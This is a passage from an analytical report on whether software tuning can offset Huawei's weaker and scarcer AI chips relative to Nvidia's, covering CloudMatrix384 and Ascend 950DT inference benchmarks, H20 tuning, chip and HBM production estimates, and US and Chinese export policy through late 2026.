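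A chipmaker's financial incentives can also outweigh the cost of tuning for its chips, even if the work takes many kernel engineers. AMD committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. It has also promised shares to OpenAI and Meta. Shan, Nishball and Xie estimate that these shares could be worth about 105% of what the two companies pay for their chips, if they buy enough and AMD's share price reaches $600.

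Patel notes that smaller operators rely on vLLM, SGLang and PyTorch, while the big laboratories maintain their own versions. In June, six weeks after V4's release, an operator running it with vLLM on MI355Xs was still far behind Nvidia's customers, even though AMD's engineers had already made the same chips much faster with their branch of SGLang.

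## Whether tuning can make up for weaker and scarcer chips

Tuning lets users get more of a chip's peak speed, but it doesn't raise that peak or add chips. Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's, and it can make far fewer of them. Huawei and DeepSeek have shown that good engineering can largely make up for slower chips in some inference work, but the shortage of chips is much harder to offset.

### How Huawei uses 384 chips as one machine

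The best-documented attempt to compensate for weaker chips is Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, describe the machine and the serving software that Huawei and the company SiliconFlow optimised for it. They tested the system with DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as V3.

Each of the machine's 48 servers holds eight Ascend 910C chips, four ordinary processors and seven switch chips. The switches connect to a second tier in four separate racks, and the links leaving a server have as much total bandwidth as those inside it. Bandwidth between servers is therefore less than 3% lower than within a server, and the added delay is less than a microsecond. In the H800 clusters on which DeepSeek trained V3, usable bandwidth between servers was only a quarter of that within a server.

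The software relies on these links most heavily for the experts. Each 910C has two dies, so the 160 chips that handle decode have 320 dies, each holding one expert. R1's 256 selectable experts take up 256 dies, copies of the shared expert 32, and spare copies of selectable experts the remaining 32. No die has to run several experts in sequence. DeepSeek's own service on H800s used 144 chips for decode, with three experts on each.

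Another 96 chips handle prefill, in groups of 16. The servers also pool their ordinary memory into a shared store for KV caches. Every chip can read the store at the same speed, so the scheduler can send a returning user to any free chip without finding the one that holds the old cache. When the store already held 90% of each prompt, prefill throughput was 2.28 times as high as without the store. The gain would have been closer to tenfold if reusing old entries took no time, but the chip still has to fetch them and use them in attention.

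Zuo and colleagues also timed the exchange of tokens between experts spread over 256 dies. Sending the tokens out took 152 microseconds and returning the results took 149. DeepSeek's library took 194 and 360 microseconds on 256 H800s. Over R1's 58 expert layers, the difference adds up to almost 15 milliseconds per step if none of the communication overlaps with computation. CloudMatrix also has less communication delay to hide behind computation. Alternating between two batches raised its decode throughput by only 6% to 9%, whereas SGLang's developers reported 35% on H100s.

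### How its speed compares with Nvidia's chips

Zuo and colleagues set their results beside published figures for R1 and V3 on Nvidia's Hopper chips. All figures are tokens per second per chip:

| System | Prefill | Prefill with perfectly balanced experts | Decode | Time per output token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384, Ascend 910C | 5,655 | 6,688 | 1,943 | 49 ms |
| SGLang, H100 | 6,288 | 7,417 | 2,172 | 56 ms |
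| DeepSeek's live service, H800 | 4,026 | – | 1,850 | about 50 ms |
| DeepSeek's test run, H800 | – | 7,839 | 2,325 | 50 ms |

Huawei's headline prefill figure of 6,688 is a projection that assumes every expert receives an equal share of the tokens. The measured rate was 5,655, about 10% below SGLang's on the H100. DeepSeek's test run is in the balanced column because Zuo and colleagues think its tokens were spread almost evenly across the experts.

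The decode comparison is also close but not exact. CloudMatrix kept to a limit of 50 milliseconds per token, while SGLang's H100s did not. The SGLang and DeepSeek test runs served 128 users per chip, compared with 96 for CloudMatrix. The CloudMatrix and SGLang figures both assume the model accepts 70% of drafted tokens.

The chips used different 8-bit formats because the 910C has no FP8 circuits. Huawei converted R1 to INT8, which stores whole numbers with a shared scale factor. The conversion needed no retraining, and the most sensitive operations stayed in 16 or 32 bits. On 16 benchmarks, the converted model scored about as well as DeepSeek's official service. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, for example, the converted model scored 90.8% and the official service scored 91.1%.

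Zuo and colleagues emphasise output per unit of rated arithmetic speed, on which the 910C beats the H100 by 18% in prefill and 17% in decode. That measure suits prefill, but decode depends more on memory bandwidth, where the 910C's 3.2 terabytes a second almost equal the H100's 3.35. For each terabyte a second of bandwidth, CloudMatrix generated about 610 tokens a second and the H100 about 650. With its software, Huawei seems to get roughly as much from its hardware as Nvidia's customers get from theirs, at least for this model.

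Tests of individual kernels also show Huawei's software using nearly as large a share of its chip's peak performance as DeepSeek's does on Nvidia's H800. Huawei's attention kernel reached 84% of peak memory bandwidth, compared with 90% for DeepSeek's. When arithmetic was the limit, Huawei's kernel reached 65% of peak arithmetic throughput and DeepSeek's reached 67%.

Faster replies cost Huawei a lot of throughput, as they do on Nvidia's chips:

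| Limit per output token | Users per chip | Speed per user | Output per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 96 | 20 tokens/s | 1,943 tokens/s |
| 30 ms | 24 | 41 tokens/s | 974 tokens/s |
| 15 ms | 8 | 67 tokens/s | 538 tokens/s |

A report by Huawei's xDeepServe team, *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), gives a higher peak of 2,400 tokens a second per chip at about 50 milliseconds per token. The system also runs in production, where the team aims for 35 milliseconds per token in most cases and a first token within two seconds. In one arrangement, the team ran R1 and V3 on all 768 dies of a CloudMatrix, with 480 for attention and 288 for the experts.

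The main weakness of Huawei's comparison is that it uses older Nvidia chips. The H100 dates from 2022, and systems built with either the H100 or the H800 have only eight chips in a scale-up domain. Nvidia's much faster NVL72 removed that limit. CloudMatrix shows that Huawei could roughly match Nvidia's previous generation on a carefully tuned model.

Huawei's chips also use more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on the 910B and 910C. It has computing power equal to an estimated 81,000 H100s and draws 170 megawatts before cooling, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A B200 needs roughly 0.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, even with cooling included. Huang says China has data centres with power but no chips. If he is right, the extra electricity use is less of a handicap in China than it would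 be elsewhere.

### DeepSeek's figures for the Ascend 950DT

More recent evidence comes from DeepSeek. When it published its DeepInfer software on 1 December 2026, it also released measurements from its live V4.1-Flash service, which runs on 128-chip systems of the Ascend 950DT. ifeng's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports these figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average prompt | 98,440 tokens |
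| Median time to first token | 277 ms |
| Speed per stream | 137.9 tokens/s |
| Share of prompt tokens already in the cache | 97.2% |
| Prefill per card, without cache hits | 26,030 tokens/s |
| Prefill per card, with cache hits | 929,600 tokens/s |

The last figure is almost 36 times the one above it because it includes about 903,600 tokens a second whose results were already in the cache. Each card computed only 26,030 new tokens a second, or 2.8% of the roughly 929,600 prompt tokens that DeepSeek counts in the larger figure. The smaller figure is the right one for comparing the 950DT's computing speed with another chip's.

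A hit rate that high is plausible for long conversations and coding agents, which resend the whole history with every request. The average request contained only about 2,760 new tokens, which one card could process in about 110 milliseconds. That is consistent with the 277 milliseconds to the first token. Without the cache, one card would have needed 3.8 seconds to process the full prompt.

The prefill rate also suggests that DeepSeek uses the chip well. If V4.1-Flash uses 13 billion parameters per token, as V4-Flash does, processing 26,030 tokens takes about 680 trillion operations, not counting attention. That is two thirds of what a 950DT can do in a second in FP8. The estimate depends on the model's size and on how much of the work runs in FP4, where the chip's peak speed is twice as high.

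According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the figures cover two hours of DeepSeek's own traffic. They show that Huawei's chip can run a commercial service with long prompts and quick replies. Two hours is too short to show how the service performs under peak demand, during hardware failures or with fewer cache hits. The cost per token can't be calculated from the speed per stream alone, because it also depends on how many users shared a chip during decode.

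DeepSeek published no results for an Nvidia chip under the same load. The figures can't be compared with those for CloudMatrix either, because V4.1-Flash is a different model from R1. But DeepInfer also supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and its licence lets anyone use the code. An operator with both kinds of chip could replay the same requests on each and measure the difference.

DeepSeek also calculates that each card generates about 117.9 yuan of revenue an hour at its off-peak prices, or around $17 at seven yuan to the dollar. At that rate, a 950DT that costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, would bring in its purchase price after about 50 days of continuous use. This estimate leaves out the cost of servers, electricity and staff, but it suggests a chip can be much slower than Nvidia's best and still be a good investment.

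### Tuning Nvidia's H20

Tuning also helps Nvidia's restricted chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for China under American export rules, with little arithmetic speed but plenty of memory bandwidth. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro*, published in August 2026, describes how engineers adapted SGLang to run the 1.6-trillion-parameter model on the H20.

| | H20 (141 GB version) | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
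|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic speed | 0.3 PFLOP/s (FP8) | 2 PFLOP/s (FP4) | 13.5 PFLOP/s (FP4) |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.8 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |

For a single user, a server with eight H20s generated up to 271 tokens a second, compared with 384 in the best published B300 result that LMSYS cites. The B300 was only 1.42 times as fast, although it has about 46 times the arithmetic speed and 1.67 times the bandwidth. This fits the roofline rule that single-user decode is limited mainly by memory bandwidth. However, the H20 server could not serve many users at that speed, and at a context of a million tokens it had room for only one user.

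The tuning also helped with larger batches. With 32 requests per chip and short contexts, throughput rose from 320 to 703 tokens a second per chip, a factor of 2.2. Fusing the experts' activation function with the conversion to a smaller number format removed a round trip to memory and raised throughput by 44%. Placing busy experts according to real traffic added 13.5%, and a better method for scoring drafted tokens added 23%.

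At a million tokens, the engineers gained even more by freeing memory. They stored the experts' weights in FP4, although the H20 has no FP4 circuits, and kept a more compact record for the compressed cache. Each chip could then handle four requests at once instead of one, and its throughput rose from 27 to 177 tokens a second.

Prefill improved much less, by about a third on average, because arithmetic is the H20's weak point. Prefilling a million-token prompt still took 43.7 seconds on 32 chips. The Ascend 950DT has over three times the H20's FP8 speed, so it should do much better at prefill.

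The H20 results make Huawei's achievement look less unusual. Software can bring any chip with good bandwidth close to the decode performance of a much stronger one. Chinese operators who already own H20s can also get more than twice the output from them without buying Ascends.

### How many chips Huawei can make

Skilled engineers can retune a chip in weeks, but they can't increase the supply that quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so the gap in computing power is far wider, with Huawei producing the equivalent of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's total is under 4% of Nvidia's, and would be only 6% at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei.

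Memory is the main limit. Epoch AI breaks Huawei's production down by where the memory comes from:

| Chip | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that isn't HBM, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

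Only 16% of the chips would use Chinese HBM. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. The smuggling figures are especially uncertain because Epoch AI infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output of computing power could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, and its chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, so the total gap is almost 200 times. Epoch AI expects the gap in HBM to shrink to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese factories expand, while the gap in computing power per gigabyte grows to nine times. The total gap would still be about 100 times, and Huawei's slower chips would account for nearly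 as much of it as its smaller supply of memory.

Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with each of the next two generations, ending with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. The next version of its manufacturing process should fit only about 20% more transistors per square millimetre, so most of the improvement has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. The 970 should come close to the peak speed of Nvidia's B200 about four years after that chip appeared. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead per chip to grow from almost sevenfold to about 17.5-fold next year.

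Huawei's larger systems may not use their links as well as CloudMatrix does. The Atlas 950 SuperPoD can't give every pair of chips full bandwidth at once. Data travelling between distant chips passes through shared links that may be congested, so Huawei's software will have to keep most traffic between neighbouring chips.

Huawei's longer-term plan relies on LogicFolding, which stacks layers of processor circuits on top of one another. It will try this on phone chips first, partly because small dies have fewer defects. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone-sized dies worked, only 12% of dies as large as those in leading AI chips would. About half of two-die stacks would then work at the phone size, and about 1% at the larger size. The first Ascend AI chip with LogicFolding isn't due until 2030, and Nvidia should have its own stacked chips, made on a more advanced process, by 2028.

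These projections could be wrong in either direction. McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations is more pessimistic about Huawei, concluding that even a hundredfold increase in its chip production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, which imply that a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly four times what Nvidia should produce this year, though nobody expects Huawei to grow nearly that fast.

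### Could tuning close a 25-fold gap?

If Huawei had to close the gap of roughly 25 times through software alone, every Ascend chip would have to do the work of 25. The table shows how much of that gap would remain if Huawei achieved some of the largest gains measured on other chips, and Nvidia's customers gained nothing:

| Measured gain | Factor | Gap that would remain |
|---|---|---|
| V4-Pro on Nvidia's B200, first six weeks | 1.7 | 15 times |
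| V4-Pro on the H20 with 32 requests per chip | 2.2 | 11 times |
| A faster serving engine on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 | 4.8 | 5 times |
| V4-Pro on AMD's MI355X, first 26 days | 14 to 19 | 1.3 to 1.8 times |

The third row comes from a SemiAnalysis test that Epoch AI cites, in which SGLang produced 9,228 tokens a second per chip and vLLM produced 1,920 at the same speed per user. The gap shows how much throughput an operator can lose by choosing the slower software. An operator who already uses the faster engine would gain nothing by switching.

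AMD's result comes closest to a 25-fold gain, but its first version ran much of the model on slow, general-purpose code. Huawei's engineers have already done that early optimization on the important models. Better software can make a chip that runs at 30% of its peak at most 3.3 times as fast. To become 25 times as fast, the chip would have to start at 4% of its peak or less. Huawei's attention kernel on CloudMatrix already reached 84% of peak memory bandwidth, so perfect software could make it only about 1.2 times as fast.

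Whole services waste more than single kernels, and less popular models have had much less attention. Because CANN is less mature than CUDA, Huawei probably has more to gain from tuning than Nvidia does. If Huawei doubled its average output per chip while Nvidia's stayed the same, the gap would fall to a factor of about 12.

Nvidia's output will also rise. If Nvidia's customers achieved on all their workloads the 1.7-fold gain that Shan and colleagues measured on the B200, Huawei would need a gain of more than 40-fold to catch up.

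Changing the models is a more promising route. A smaller cache helps every vendor, but it could also make Huawei less dependent on HBM. Half of Huawei's chips this year are 950PRs, which don't use HBM but are slow at decode. If models moved much less data, such chips could handle more of the decode work, and Huawei could expand production without waiting for HBM. Epoch AI mentions this possibility but points out that the same advances would also relieve Nvidia's memory shortage.

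### Why bandwidth per dollar looks better for Huawei

Huawei's chips may be quite competitive for decode. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's B300, at about $40,000, with Huawei's 950DT, at an assumed price of $20,000. The B300 has twice the memory bandwidth, so bandwidth per dollar is the same, but it provides 3.4 times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar.

Huawei compares better on bandwidth because memory speeds have improved more slowly than arithmetic speeds, so being several years behind leaves it with a smaller gap. The comparison leaves out that a buyer needs two 950DTs to match one B300, along with more servers, links and power. The price rises that Huawei's customers have reported would also weaken its position.

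Bandwidth per dollar also doesn't measure how many chips are for sale. Huawei's 2026 shipments would provide about 3.9 million terabytes a second of memory bandwidth, counting all 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's figures imply nearly 70 million for Nvidia. That gap is about 18-fold, which is smaller than the 25-fold gap in arithmetic but still far larger than the gains tuning normally brings.

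Even so, a small, well-tuned model with a high cache hit rate can be cheap and widely available in China despite the chip shortage. At the rate DeepSeek measured, one 950DT can do the prefill for about nine average V4.1-Flash requests a second. A thousand of them running constantly could handle the prefill for about 800 million requests a day, though decode would need additional chips.

Total capacity matters more for larger models, agents that work for hours, research and training. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, for example, uses nearly four times as many parameters per token as V4-Flash. 华侨网's *DeepSeek被曝将采购16万颗华为昇腾950DT* (2026) reports that DeepSeek said a lack of high-end computing power severely limits how much of the Pro model it can offer. DeepSeek expected to cut the Pro price sharply once Huawei's 950 systems shipped in volume.

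### DeepSeek's plan for 160,000 Ascend chips

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) stresses that this is a reported plan, not a completed deployment. DeepSeek didn't respond to requests for comment and Huawei didn't immediately comment, according to *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian translation of the Bloomberg story.

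The timing depends on how many chips Huawei can make. One of Bloomberg's sources expected shortages of advanced memory and other components to limit production of the 950DT to hundreds of thousands this year. Epoch AI estimates 320,000, so DeepSeek's order would take half. Huawei also has other customers and is trying to export small quantities. The sources said filling DeepSeek's order could take more than a year.

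In rated arithmetic speed, 160,000 of these chips equal about 81,000 H100s, the same as Huawei's existing site at Horinger. Nvidia ships roughly that much computing capacity every 31 hours, based on Epoch AI's figures for 2026. Epoch AI also estimated in November that Horinger had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In memory bandwidth, which matters more for decode, DeepSeek's cluster would equal about 80,000 B300s.

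DeepSeek intends to use the chips for inference and has no current plans to train models on them, although Huawei also markets the 950DT for training. By contrast, according to 华侨网, the delivery and services company Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model from scratch on 50,000 Chinese chips. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models, has reportedly opened part of a data centre that uses Chinese chips for training and has a planned capacity of about one gigawatt. DeepSeek's site should eventually reach a similar size, and the 160,000 Ascends would fill only part of it.

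## How chip sales and bans change where engineers put their effort

DeepSeek has at least three possible reasons for filling its new data centre with Huawei's chips. Washington bans the sale of Nvidia's best chips, Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese ones, and DeepSeek may fear that Washington will later ban chips it now allows. Huang claims that selling more American chips would keep Chinese models tuned for them. Lifting American bans could slow the move to Huawei if the bans caused it, but American sales policy may make little difference if Beijing caused it.

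### From the first ban to the H20

The United States first restricted AI chip sales to China in October 2022, when it barred Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then made versions with slower links between chips for Chinese customers, including the H800. In October 2023 the Commerce Department banned those too. It also blocked sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* Nvidia next designed the H20, which is much slower at arithmetic.

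Chinese companies bought each of these chips in turn. All the chips ran CUDA, so engineers had little reason to change platforms. Even with better chips banned, DeepSeek designed V3 to suit Nvidia's H800.

In April 2025 the Trump administration halted H20 sales by requiring a licence. It reversed the decision in July, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. But this time Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about the chip's security and urged companies not to buy it, and sales barely recovered.

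### Washington allows the H200 and Beijing holds it back

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China, and AMD its MI325X chips, for a 25% fee to the government, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The government collects the fee as a tariff when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, enter the United States on their way to China.

The new policy took effect on 15 January 2026. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets out the terms. The bureau, the Commerce Department's export control office, had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences. It now decides case by case if a chip stays below two limits:

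| | Limit | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance | 21,000 | About 16,000 | About 54,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 6,500 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s | 8,000 GB/s |

Total processing performance is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The limits allow exports of Nvidia's H200 but not its Blackwell chips. An exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay American customers' orders. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.

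Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave a reason similar to Huang's, saying in a bureau press release that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Chinese companies received few of the chips. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, reports. Beijing was by then relaxing its position a little:

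| Month in 2026 | What Beijing told companies | What they got |
|---|---|---|
| July | They could apply to buy limited numbers of H200s for training | Very few |
| August | It would license imports case by case | About 10,000 each for ByteDance and Tencent |
| November | It had still not approved large-scale imports | About 10,000 each for several large internet companies |

The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports that officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others in July that they would be allowed to buy the chips. Companies had to state how many they wanted and why, and total approvals might stay below 200,000. Officials wanted to meet the demand for AI without hurting Chinese chip makers, and were also concerned about cybersecurity. Analysts cited in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) thought Beijing meant to "temporarily ease the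 training bottleneck" while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal. The first deliveries followed within weeks, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

Beijing's limit was much tighter than Washington's. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts each company's American allowance at up to 100,000 chips, so the ten approved companies could have bought up to a million in total. Beijing was considering allowing less than a fifth of that. It also required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. But the American rule eased exports only to users in China and Macau, and exports to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries still faced a presumption of refusal. Hong Kong fits both sets of rules because it is outside the mainland but American export law treats it as part of China.

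About 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong by early November, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so the stockpile would provide about two thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from all of Huawei's 2026 production. If the number is right, Beijing was giving up a great deal of computing power to limit Chinese companies' dependence on Nvidia.

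But the number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ended 25 October, and less in the quarter before. At an illustrative price of $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of the stored chips as sales, or other sellers had brought them to Hong Kong, or the sources overestimated the number.

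On 17 November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, did not explain why.

### The position in December 2026

Nvidia still cannot sell Blackwell data-centre chips to China. Washington would consider licences for the H200, but Nvidia isn't shipping it and Beijing isn't admitting it in large numbers. Chinese companies have turned to a weaker product that needs no special arrangement. Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026) describes orders from those three companies for more than three million RTX PRO 5500s, a workstation card that costs about $11,400.

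Nvidia told partners they might get only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for, or 150,000 to 300,000 cards for the three companies. Buyers who expect so little have a reason to order more than they need, so the orders overstate demand. They still show that large Chinese companies want Nvidia chips, even ones Nvidia did not design for big clusters. Nvidia blamed "outdated" American curbs for the situation, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*.

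Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy, but the Commerce Department meanwhile moved to stop this in mid-November. The rule's stated aim is to prevent companies from getting around the ban through data centres in third countries (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must now identify their end users (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The department also requires additional licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion.

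Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act by the end of the year. The act would write the Blackwell ban into law for at least 18 months, making it harder to undo.

### What the market share figures measure

Published figures for Nvidia's share of the Chinese market, including the fall from 95% to zero cited by Huang, use different definitions, so they do not form a single series. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction as Nvidia struggles* gives shares for 2022 and 2025, and The Next Web's *US export controls are pushing China’s AI chip industry away from GPUs* reports a May 2026 forecast by Morgan Stanley.

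| Period | Share | Who says so | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Nvidia 95% | Nvidia | Its peak share, before American controls |
| 2025 | Nvidia 55%, Chinese suppliers 41% | Tom's Hardware, without naming a source | AI server hardware, over the whole year |
| Since the 2025 restrictions | Nvidia "effectively nothing" | Huang, as Reuters paraphrases him | AI chips for data centres |
| 2026 (forecast) | Huawei 62%, Cambricon 14%, Baidu and Alibaba about 5% each | Morgan Stanley | China's "domestic AI accelerator market" |

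The 2025 figure probably counts chips regardless of speed or price, so a small card has the same weight as a large one. Huawei shipped 812,000 chips that year, about half of the Chinese suppliers' total. If those suppliers had 41% of the market, all vendors shipped about four million chips, including about 2.2 million from Nvidia. The annual figure also combines the months before and after Nvidia's H20 sales stopped in April.

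The figure of zero for Nvidia's sales was wrong for at least one later quarter. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips between late July and late October, although many of them may never have reached the mainland. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, an average of $3 billion a quarter, so Nvidia's Hopper sales were four fifths of that quarterly average.

The Morgan Stanley forecast is also ambiguous because "domestic" could mean all AI chips sold in China or only those that Chinese companies make. In the second case, we can't infer anything about Nvidia from it.

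All these figures measure only new sales, but engineers also tune for chips their companies already own, rent abroad or buy from smugglers. Nvidia's share of the chips Chinese engineers use must therefore be much higher than its share of recent legal sales.

### What Chinese laboratories do when they can get Nvidia chips

Smuggling and foreign rentals show what Chinese companies choose when neither government's limits restrict them. At his Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Huang said, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China.

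At a Senate hearing, Jensen Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls and had not knowingly diverted any chips. Senators asked him mainly about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, but that Megaspeed had blocked some inspections, according to Associated Press' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is also investigating.

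McGuire complains that Huang didn't say how many chips went to Megaspeed or on to China. The testimony confirms that Chinese buyers want Nvidia chips enough to break the law for them, but without those numbers it doesn't show how much of their computing they do on such chips.

Megaspeed's growth suggests that the demand is large. The company ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and no record of running data centres. It then won a major commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars in financing and spent billions on AI chips. Sellers needed no licence because Megaspeed was, on paper, a Singaporean company. Hendrix records that at the hearing, Senator Tim Scott also cited reports of Chinese developers remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

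By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than six million yuan on the Chinese mainland, about three times as much as a year earlier. That is roughly $110,000 per chip, including its share of the server. Servers with Blackwell chips, which nobody can legally export to China, cost more than 20 million yuan. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's newest decode chip costs only $20,000.

The price premium on Nvidia chips suggests that Chinese labs still want them. The premium partly reflects a general shortage, since Ascend prices have risen too, and it doesn't show whether buyers are paying for CUDA or for better hardware.

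**Did DeepSeek train V4 on banned chips?** Early in 2026, an unnamed senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model, presumably V4, on Blackwell chips. The statement alone doesn't establish how many Blackwells DeepSeek used or how it got them. V4's FP4 weights don't show whether it was trained on Blackwells, because older chips can simulate FP4 rounding during training.

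DeepSeek's published code shows more clearly that someone tuned its models for Blackwell. Its MegaMoE kernel runs on Blackwell chips, and its DeepInfer software supports them. Engineers can hardly get such kernels to run well without access to the chips. That access could have been legal, because Chinese companies could rent Blackwells abroad until last month.

If the allegation is true, DeepSeek preferred Nvidia's newest chips for its most demanding work, while giving Huawei early access to the finished model. That would weaken Huang's argument for legal sales, because DeepSeek would have stayed on CUDA even without them. It would also weaken the claim that Ascend had become good enough for everything.

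### How engineering work followed the rules

If sales kept Chinese engineers on CUDA, one would expect work on Ascend to slow when Washington allowed more exports. The main events of the past 15 months show no such pattern:

| Date | Nvidia chips available to DeepSeek | DeepSeek's work on Ascend |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Washington allows the H20, Beijing discourages it | V3.2-Exp runs on Ascend on its first day |
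| April 2026 | Washington allows the H200, Beijing blocks it | V4 runs on Ascend on its first day, after months of rewriting |
| September 2026 | Beijing has offered DeepSeek a limited number of H200s | DeepSeek releases its main kernel libraries for Ascend |
| December 2026 | Nvidia has stopped shipping the H200 | DeepSeek publishes its serving software for Ascend |

DeepSeek did more for Huawei at each step, regardless of what Washington allowed. This is weak evidence of how chip sales affect its work, however, because DeepSeek never had a large legal supply of Nvidia chips. It would probably have received only a small part of the 200,000 H200s that Beijing was considering, compared with the 160,000 Huawei Ascends it reportedly plans to install. Nobody has yet seen what a Chinese laboratory does when it can buy as many good Nvidia chips as it wants.

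The bans did not stop work on CUDA either. DeepSeek published most of the same libraries for Nvidia's chips first. It now maintains code for both vendors, so its work on Ascend seems to have mostly added to its Nvidia work rather than replaced it.

Contributions to Huawei's CANN software are harder to interpret. Huawei says outside developers now outnumber its own, but it also opened the source code and promised them development boards, which would have attracted some of them even if American rules had never changed. Better evidence would come from following the same engineers over time and counting how much code each Chinese company contributes to Ascend and CUDA support in shared projects such as vLLM and SGLang.

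The clearest division is between training and inference. DeepSeek reportedly failed to train a model on Ascend in 2025, and Tom's Hardware reports that China had to drop its demands to use domestic chips for training because those chips could not match Nvidia's. Under the July 2026 guidance, officials would let companies buy H200s for training but wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference.

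Huang's feedback loop depends heavily on inference, so if Beijing reserves inference for Chinese chips, H200 sales would do little to keep Chinese customers on Nvidia's stack.

Selling chips for training would still have some effect, because developers would keep choosing model dimensions that suit those chips. Training also involves a lot of inference, since a model learns to reason by generating answers that software grades. A lab that trains on Nvidia's chips therefore needs fast inference kernels for them, and if it publishes those kernels, Nvidia's customers elsewhere benefit.

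### Three explanations for the move to Huawei

The three explanations predict different behaviour once Washington allows sales again:

| Main cause | What should happen after Washington reopens sales |
|---|---|
| American bans | Companies return to Nvidia, and their work on Ascend slows |
| Beijing's industrial policy | Companies try to buy, but Chinese officials hold them back |
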